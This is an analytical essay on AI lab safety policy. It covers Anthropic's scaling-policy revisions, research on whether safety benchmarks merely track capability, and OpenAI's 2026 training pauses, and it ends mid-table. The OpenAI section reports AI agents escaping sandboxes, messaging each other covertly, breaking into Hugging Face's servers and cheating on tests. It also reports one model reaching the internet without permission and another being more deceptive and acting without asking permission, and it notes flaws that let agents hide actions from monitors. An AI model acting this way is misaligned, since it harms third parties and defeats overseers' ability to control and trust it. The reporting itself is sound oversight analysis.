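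Just over a week before the launch, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal the model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this, and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards on a public model. That argument is reasonable, but because Anthropic relaxed the standard days before first having to meet it, the company can't easily show that it would have met the old one.

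### The promise to define the next level first

The Opus 4 launch also drew attention to Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including tests for early warning signs, before it trained an ASL-3 model. The promise was meant to stop engineers from reaching a new level of danger before anyone had decided how to recognise the next. On the day of the launch, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic was releasing a model under ASL-3 without having published a full definition of ASL-4.

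A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as groups of safeguards, which different abilities could trigger. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise had also covered the warning-sign tests, which were still missing.

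Anthropic had dropped the promise on March 31, 2025, less than two months before the launch. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says this was because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so defining a whole level at a time would add needless complexity. The company instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary of the March revision on its policy updates page mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced. According to Obsolete, a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page did show the change.

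Anthropic has a fair case for revising the promise. A model might become expert at biology long before it could do AI research by itself, and there is no reason why the safeguards for both should change on the same day. But the old promise guaranteed safety researchers a head start, and the new one does not. Engineers used to have to wait for researchers to work out the next set of tests. Under the revised rule, researchers could still be writing those tests while engineers train the model that needs them.

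### What version 3.0 requires

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The 2025 version opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the demanding safeguards for future models in the second group.

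Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, regardless of what its rivals do. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with nonbinding goals for security, alignment and other safety work, and publicly grade its own progress on them.

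The rules for stopping are in an appendix on competitors. They depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that it could do the work of large, first-rate research teams or dramatically speed it up. For AI research, version 3.0 sets the threshold at making two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
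| Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, for as long as it needs, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
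| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

News reports left out some of the first rule's conditions. Purnell correctly wrote in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* that the company would no longer delay dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But for the rule to apply, the model must also be highly capable, and there must be clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one like it.

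Suppose Anthropic and one rival are each a few months from a highly capable model, and the rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first rule doesn't apply. The second doesn't apply either, because the rival can't show that its model is safe. Anthropic may therefore go ahead with a model whose dangers it has not contained, whereas the 2023 policy would have required it to stop. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that rivals already impose, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in a Risk Report and describe what it has done to press for regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

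Later versions kept the same conditions. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. But a promise to consider something is very hard to break, so outsiders can learn little from it about what the company will do.

The July edition also redefines a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its previous pace and automated research is probably one of the reasons. Anthropic concedes that this threshold has been difficult to define precisely.

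### Whether a careful company should pause alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company stops to build safeguards and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research.

Suppose Anthropic leads a careless rival by three months and needs nine months to finish a safeguard. If Anthropic stops development, nobody advances the frontier for three months. Then the rival overtakes it, and for the next six months the most advanced model in the world has the rival's weak protections. If Anthropic continues, it keeps the most advanced model, but that model lacks the safeguard too. Stopping therefore delays the frontier by three months but then puts a worse company in front for six. The harm from those six months depends on how much safer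 Anthropic's model without the safeguard would be than the rival's. If both could cause the same catastrophe, the three-month delay is worth having.

The example also assumes that the rival carries on regardless. Anthropic admitted in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, though it thought it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI paused some of its training several times in 2026, so short pauses are possible even in a close race. The pause that Anthropic was worried about could last much longer. Its later safety levels might have required security against the best-equipped government hackers, which the research institute RAND judged in a report to be "currently not possible" for a company without help from the national security services. Without that help, Anthropic's promise to wait could have stopped its development indefinitely.

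The second reason is that the thresholds proved hard to measure. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a trial ends, stronger models are available. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the results were too ambiguous to persuade them.

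This explains why the policy failed to influence other people. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to stop following the rule itself. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, it applied them anyway. That worked because the safeguards came, in Anthropic's words, "at reasonable costs". The main change by 2026 was that being cautious meant giving up more.

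The old policy included a threshold for automated AI research, for example. If a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

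In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund explain why a safety threshold can make a company less honest. If announcing that a model has crossed the threshold would trigger a ruinous pause, the company has a strong motive not to announce it. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use an exception to escape it, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, although their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative.

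From its second version, the policy included a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. On paper, then, the pause that Anthropic gave up in 2026 had been conditional for more than a year. Williams and Freund argue that the starting point has still changed. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

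### What a voluntary rule can guarantee

Many people had understood the policy as a promise that Anthropic could not easily take back. They argued about this in the comments on *responsible scaling policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The commenter objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever the time comes to pause. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise.

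Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He added that his earlier writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses. He suspected there was some truth in the complaints, but he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Another defender argued that the policy had only ever made sense as a step towards regulation, and that it was reasonable to try something else now that such regulation looked very unlikely.

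Anthropic formally answered the charge in 2025, telling Obsolete that it can't change the policy at will. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This process prevents one executive from making a hasty change under pressure, but it can't stop a change that all the company's leaders want. They are most likely to agree on one when following the rule would hurt the company.

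Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) notes that the revision came during a dispute with the Trump administration, in which Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Money alone is too simple an explanation for the revision, since Anthropic was giving up an important customer for one principle in the same weeks that it relaxed another. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on bad motives, because an executive who sincerely comes to believe that pausing would make the world less safe will rewrite the rule just as surely as a greedy one.

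Dropping the promise also removed a useful signal. If a leading company stopped work at great expense, governments would have reason to think the danger was real. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic used it to call the risk unacceptable and then justify going ahead. They consider the loss smaller than it looks, though, because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They also fear that other companies will drop similar promises without publishing similar reports.

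Those companies include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had followed Anthropic's first policy with similar ones. The shared idea is that a company first tests its models for dangerous abilities, then holds back any it judges too risky until it has sufficient safeguards. But Obsolete cites reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, and that Google DeepMind had published the safety report on its flagship model weeks after releasing the model. These reports don't prove that either company broke its framework, but they do suggest that there is too little time for the testing that must come before a decision to wait.

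A law could bind all the companies at once, which would address both Anthropic's fear of pausing alone and its critics' complaint that it can rewrite its own rules. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further, proposing that the US government have the power to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Companies that broke the rules repeatedly would face rising fines tied to their worldwide revenue. The proposal would apply only to large developers' models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The blocking power covers releasing a model, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy could also stop the company from training one.

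## Do safety benchmarks measure more than general capability?

By 2026 Anthropic could not always tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Funders of safety research have a similar problem when they judge its results. A new model may do better than its predecessor on a safety benchmark because its developer found a way to make it safer, or because it is more capable and does better on almost every test. Since 2022, some researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by comparing models' safety scores with their general capability.

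### Comparing safety gains with capability gains

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed judging safety work by whether it improves the balance between safety and capability. They argued that a smarter model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage, by itself or in the hands of a malicious user.

Suppose model B gets a higher safety score than model A and does equally well on general tasks, while model C beats A on both. B is fairly clearly safer than A, but C might not be, because its extra capability could create new dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects "capabilities externalities". They advise researchers to measure how a new method affects both safety scores and general performance, and to prefer methods that raise only the safety score.

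One example is anomaly detection, in which an image classifier has to detect pictures unlike those it was trained on. Researchers score this by the probability that the classifier gives an unusual picture a higher warning score than an ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted these detection scores against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. More accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies, even when nobody had tried to improve their detection. But some methods improved detection without making the classifier much more accurate.

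As an invented example of how to use such a plot, suppose ordinary classifiers with 75% accuracy score 80 on anomaly detection, and those with 80% accuracy score 84. If a new method raises a classifier's accuracy from 75% to 80% and its detection score to 84, the classifier is no safer than an ordinary one of the same accuracy. If the detection score rises to 84 while accuracy stays at 75%, the method has produced four points of differential progress. The trend among ordinary models gives a rough estimate of how safe a model would have been without the safety work.

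Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that researchers must advance capabilities to study some long-term dangers, an argument Anthropic made a year later. They replied that safety researchers had plenty of neglected problems to work on and could leave capabilities to the many people already advancing them. They also doubted that a well-meaning company could keep a lead over the whole field. But they did not want safety and capabilities researchers to become opponents, and compared safety researchers to information security engineers, who have their own goals but work with other software engineers.

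### How the 2024 study measured capability

Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Hendrycks and Mazeika, applied this idea to dozens of safety benchmarks. "Safetywashing" means presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first calculated a single capability score for each model. They collected results on 12 benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most. Each model's sum was its capability score. With two equally weighted benchmarks, for example, each weight would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation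 above average on the first and two above on the second would score 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 2, or about 2.1.

The study covered 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The models came from open families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. Among the chat models, capability scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results for the chat models and 78% for the base models.

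Ren and colleagues then tested the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They compared the two sets of scores with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the calculation for two invented safety tests on five models.

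| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test X | d² | Rank on test Y | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 14 |

With five models, n × (n² − 1) is 120. Test X therefore gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and test Y gives 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

A funder who sees a correlation of 0.9 should expect scores on test X to rise as companies train better models, whether or not anyone pays for safety research. An applicant who promises a higher score should have to show that the gain will exceed this trend. A correlation of 0.3 suggests that greater capability alone will do little to raise scores on test Y, so a grant is more likely to make a difference. But five models are too few to support either decision. If the safety ranks were random, 41 of the 120 possible orders would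 give a correlation of 0.3 or more, and five would give 0.9 or more.

With 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 in 95% of cases. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low, so many of their low correlations are hard to distinguish from zero. The actual uncertainty is greater because some of the models are closely related, including eight of the 26 chat models that belong to one Qwen family.

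### Which benchmarks tracked capability

To decide what counted as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues used two comparisons. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. About half the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. These are some of the results for chat models:

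| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
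| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attacks written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

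The ethics results show that a benchmark's subject is a poor guide to whether it measures general capability. More capable models were better at recognising what people consider wrong, but they behaved worse in MACHIAVELLI's games and flattered users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge measure capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn readers not to rely on this distinction without measuring. The biological weapons result follows almost directly from the scoring, since a model that knows more biology gets a lower score.

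Whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend as much on the measure it uses as on its subject. Calibration is an example. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between a model's stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A model that always answers yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always 95% confident and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a much better Brier score of about 0.09 because the score also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for performance on the Brier score and 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

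Safetywashing can happen without dishonesty. Ren and colleagues describe how people assume that work by a safety team must be safety work, and how grant applicants emphasise safety when funders are looking for it. Companies also report safety benchmarks that correlate with capability in order to appear responsible. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses ambiguous questions to test for bias and includes questions with clear answers for comparison. Google DeepMind still reported results on the clear questions as evidence of safety, although these results had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

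### Objections to the correlation test

Ren and colleagues accept that a property can improve with capability and still matter, but they think safety researchers should mostly leave such properties to larger models and work on problems that will persist. Following this advice requires more information than a rank correlation gives. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, give dangerous medical advice in 10%, 8%, 6%, 5% and 4% of cases. Safety and capability have a rank correlation of 1, but 4% may still be far too high for a hospital, and the improvements are getting smaller. Ren and colleagues also looked at how steeply scores rose with capability, which helps, but a funder would still need to know whether the error rate will become acceptable before hospitals start using the model.

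A high correlation may also arise partly because companies that can afford the largest models spend more on making them safe. The base models provide a partial check because they have had no training as assistants. Among them, TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability, and MT-Bench had one of 0.64, so safety training is unlikely to explain most of the correlation.

A pattern among past models may not continue. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. Training models as assistants seems to have weakened the relation, and another training method could weaken or reverse it. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers recheck the correlations whenever training methods change. They note that two older robustness tests, one on language and one on images, may once have measured something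 other than general performance but now mostly track it.

The correlation test is also easy to misapply to methods, because benchmark scores that track capability across models can still reflect a real improvement in one of them. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found patterns of activity inside language models associated with honesty and used them to change the models' answers. This raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over the models' ordinary answers, without training a more capable model. Several of these researchers later worked on the safetywashing study, which classed TruthfulQA as highly prone to misuse.

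Ren and colleagues agree that comparing methods on the same model can be informative. They doubt that researchers will keep making such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because training a more capable model is an easy way to raise the score. For example, researchers studying corrupted images proposed measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually moved away from them. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer measures that separate safety from accuracy by design, as calibration error does.

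Ren and colleagues are less convincing about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They class the field as prone to safetywashing because scores on two of its benchmarks, QuALITY and GPQA, track general capability. But an oversight researcher can use hard questions to test whether a method helps a weak supervisor get reliable answers from a stronger model. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, the main result was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered, not the raw score. A method's benefit may not track capability, even if scores on the questions do. Ren and colleagues answer that researchers increasingly use the field's name for work that only improves mathematical performance.

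A method may also be valuable because it improves both safety and capability. Training on human feedback did both, although InstructGPT performed worse on some tests, a loss called an "alignment tax". Hendrycks and Mazeika had used such training as an example of a safety goal with capability side effects, since users prefer smarter models. Their test can detect these side effects, but whether they outweigh the safety benefit depends on how dangerous more capable models would be.

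Finally, a low correlation may mean only that a test is noisy. Suppose the true correlation between a safety property and capability is 0.8, but only a quarter of the variation in the test's scores reflects real differences between models. Even with a perfect measure of capability, the expected correlation is 0.8 × √0.25, or 0.4. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. MACHIAVELLI scores, for example, varied little between models, which makes the models' ranking less informative. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests a further check, which is to change a model's apparent personality and test it again. If its safety score changes while its capability score stays the same, the safety test probably measures something other than capability.

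### What later studies found

The safetywashing study excluded closed models from its main analysis, and the models it tested are now old. A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 open and closed models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It dropped eight benchmarks that did not separate the models well or had formatting problems, then checked whether tests of the same concept ranked models in a similar order.

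Capability benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agreed with each other, although reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed across the two groups about as well as within them. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they were meant to measure the same thing. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks of their own kind, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. These patterns held for models released before and after October 2024, which supports the main finding of the 2024 study and extends it to newer models.

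Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, behaved more like a measure of reasoning than of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

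Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer and scoring format predicted how similarly two safety tests ranked models about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, so a safety team could raise its refusal score by making a model more likely to refuse any request. Desai and colleagues caution that disagreement between safety tests doesn't prove that any of them is badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently.

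For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the evidence is less settled. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Across 18 models, they found almost no correlation (0.02) between one benchmark's score for recognising harmless behaviour and another's for not completing harmful tasks. With only seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

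They also found flaws in how some of these benchmarks are scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each is safe. The usual score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that called every record unsafe would catch all the unsafe ones, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct. Its F1 would be 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 real models. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but the second-lowest score on GPQA's science questions. It may have refused the harmful tasks or been unable to do them.

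Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into a capability score. Models with higher scores did better at an ordinary customer-service task, with a correlation of 0.60, but capability did not consistently predict safety. Among 21 models, more capable ones were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, and the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44. Among 40 models it was only −0.16, and the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. This suggests that developers' choices matter, although the study couldn't show which choices, or rule out differences in abilities that the knowledge tests missed.

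Studies of other agent benchmarks support the distinction between knowing what is safe and doing it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 agent safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Several benchmark teams had found that agents took actions they recognised as unsafe. A few reported early evidence that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

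Even a test that is independent of capability may be a poor measure of harm in real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% tested only for known risks and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude answer and a recipe for a weapon as equal failures. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how often users make that kind of request. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real conversations, about 0.05% concerned self-harm and 0.14% hate or toxicity. Among a million requests of all kinds, the expected number of failures is about 11 for self-harm and 69 for hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference even though the refusal rates are similar. The calculation assumes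 that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test questions, and it doesn't account for how serious each failure would be.

### What would count as success for a safety team

Suppose a company applies its safety team's methods to a new model. Its truthfulness score rises from 70 to 85, while the trend among earlier models predicted 82 from capability alone. The model resists 75% of jailbreaks, up from 60%, although the trend predicted a fall to 55%. It also refuses 6% of harmless requests, up from 2%.

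A manager who holds the service view welcomes the full 15-point gain in truthfulness, since customers don't care whether it came from the safety team or a larger model. The manager counts the extra refusals heavily against the team because customers notice them every day, and values better resistance to jailbreaks mainly if successful attacks would embarrass the company or cost it money.

Under the veto view, the result depends on the limit the company set in advance. If the model had to resist 80% of jailbreaks, it is not ready. The safety team has succeeded if its tests showed this reliably and in time to stop the release. The correlation with capability does not affect that decision, because the trend across models does not change how dangerous this one is. The correlation is more useful a year earlier, when the company can use it to see that larger models will not solve the problem and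 to start work on safeguards.

The correlation test suits the separation view best. Supporters of that view would credit the team only with its differential progress, which is three points for truthfulness and 20 for resistance to jailbreaks. They would also want outside researchers to check how much of the 20 points came from making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

People who hold the mutual-support view would see no reason to penalise the team if its methods also made the model more capable. They would want both groups to work on the extra refusals next, perhaps by training the model to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that use similar words. But 12 of the 15 points for truthfulness would probably have come without the safety team, and a company that gives joint credit for everything can easily overlook this. The company would still need to compare the results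 with the trend to find out what its safety researchers had added.

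## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

A safety test changes what a company builds only if somebody with authority acts on the result. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models, the first time after its agents had attacked another company. It also delayed its largest training run and cancelled the release of a new model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already covered some of these decisions. It defined two levels of dangerous capability, requiring sufficient safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level.

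### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, away from each other. The agents got around these barriers and exchanged messages. From July 11 they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. They obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the damage came from copies of an unreleased research model, which were looking for ways to pass the test.

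The design of the test contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI also found that the research model had cheated in increasingly complex ways during training, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. Engineers and safety researchers both had reason to fix these faults, because an agent that cheats on a test also makes the test useless. OpenAI has since begun to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.

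Staff had seen warning signs long before the attack. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company traced the attack to its agents the next day, at least seven weeks after the first sighting.

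OpenAI already had a safety method that might have shortened those weeks. Its chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company used them on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests. It later estimated that its newer monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had studied the incident closely while improving its monitoring, so its estimate may not reflect how well the monitors would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

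Customers also had protections that OpenAI's researchers had left out of the tests. When the company later gave models ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, they became less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure on the same tests, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. This pattern would be expected under the service view, since customers never see internal tests.

### What stopped in August

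Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that on July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which ran programs separately from one another. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Some of that work resumed under the new controls, and some needed further changes.

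Tests of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, gave the company a second reason to slow down. On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI announced the best-known pause on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI did not say in the post when the two weeks began and ended, who had ordered the pause or whether safety staff had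 asked for it. It also did not give a test result that would allow the largest run to start.

Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued during the pause (Fortune, 2026), which was narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI wrote that it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Altman gave a broader reason for the pause than the attack. He told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down.

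During these weeks, much of the work on Astra had to wait for OpenAI to move it into more secure computing environments, and the company moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI also changed its rule for stopping a run. When monitors detect what looks like a serious security violation, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring requires extra computation equal to about 20% of the computation being monitored, an overhead known as an alignment tax.

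OpenAI started its largest training run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. That model came from the largest run the company had completed, on more than 100,000 chips, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refused advanced requests for help with hacking, and OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI had also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it. Even with these precautions, OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after saying that it might have reached the Critical level.

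### The September pause and the restart

On September 20, a research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, where it asked a public chatbot questions. OpenAI says its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. By this account, the new monitoring worked much better than the isolation measures the company had spent the summer strengthening.

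OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and improved how it monitors and shuts down models. On October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

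OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, just over three weeks after it happened. Training had resumed without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

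While that training was on hold, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Mowshowitz quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, along with OpenAI's explanation that the training pause did not include this model. The company hoped to train later models from the same base.

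| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What had to happen before it continued |
|---|---|---|
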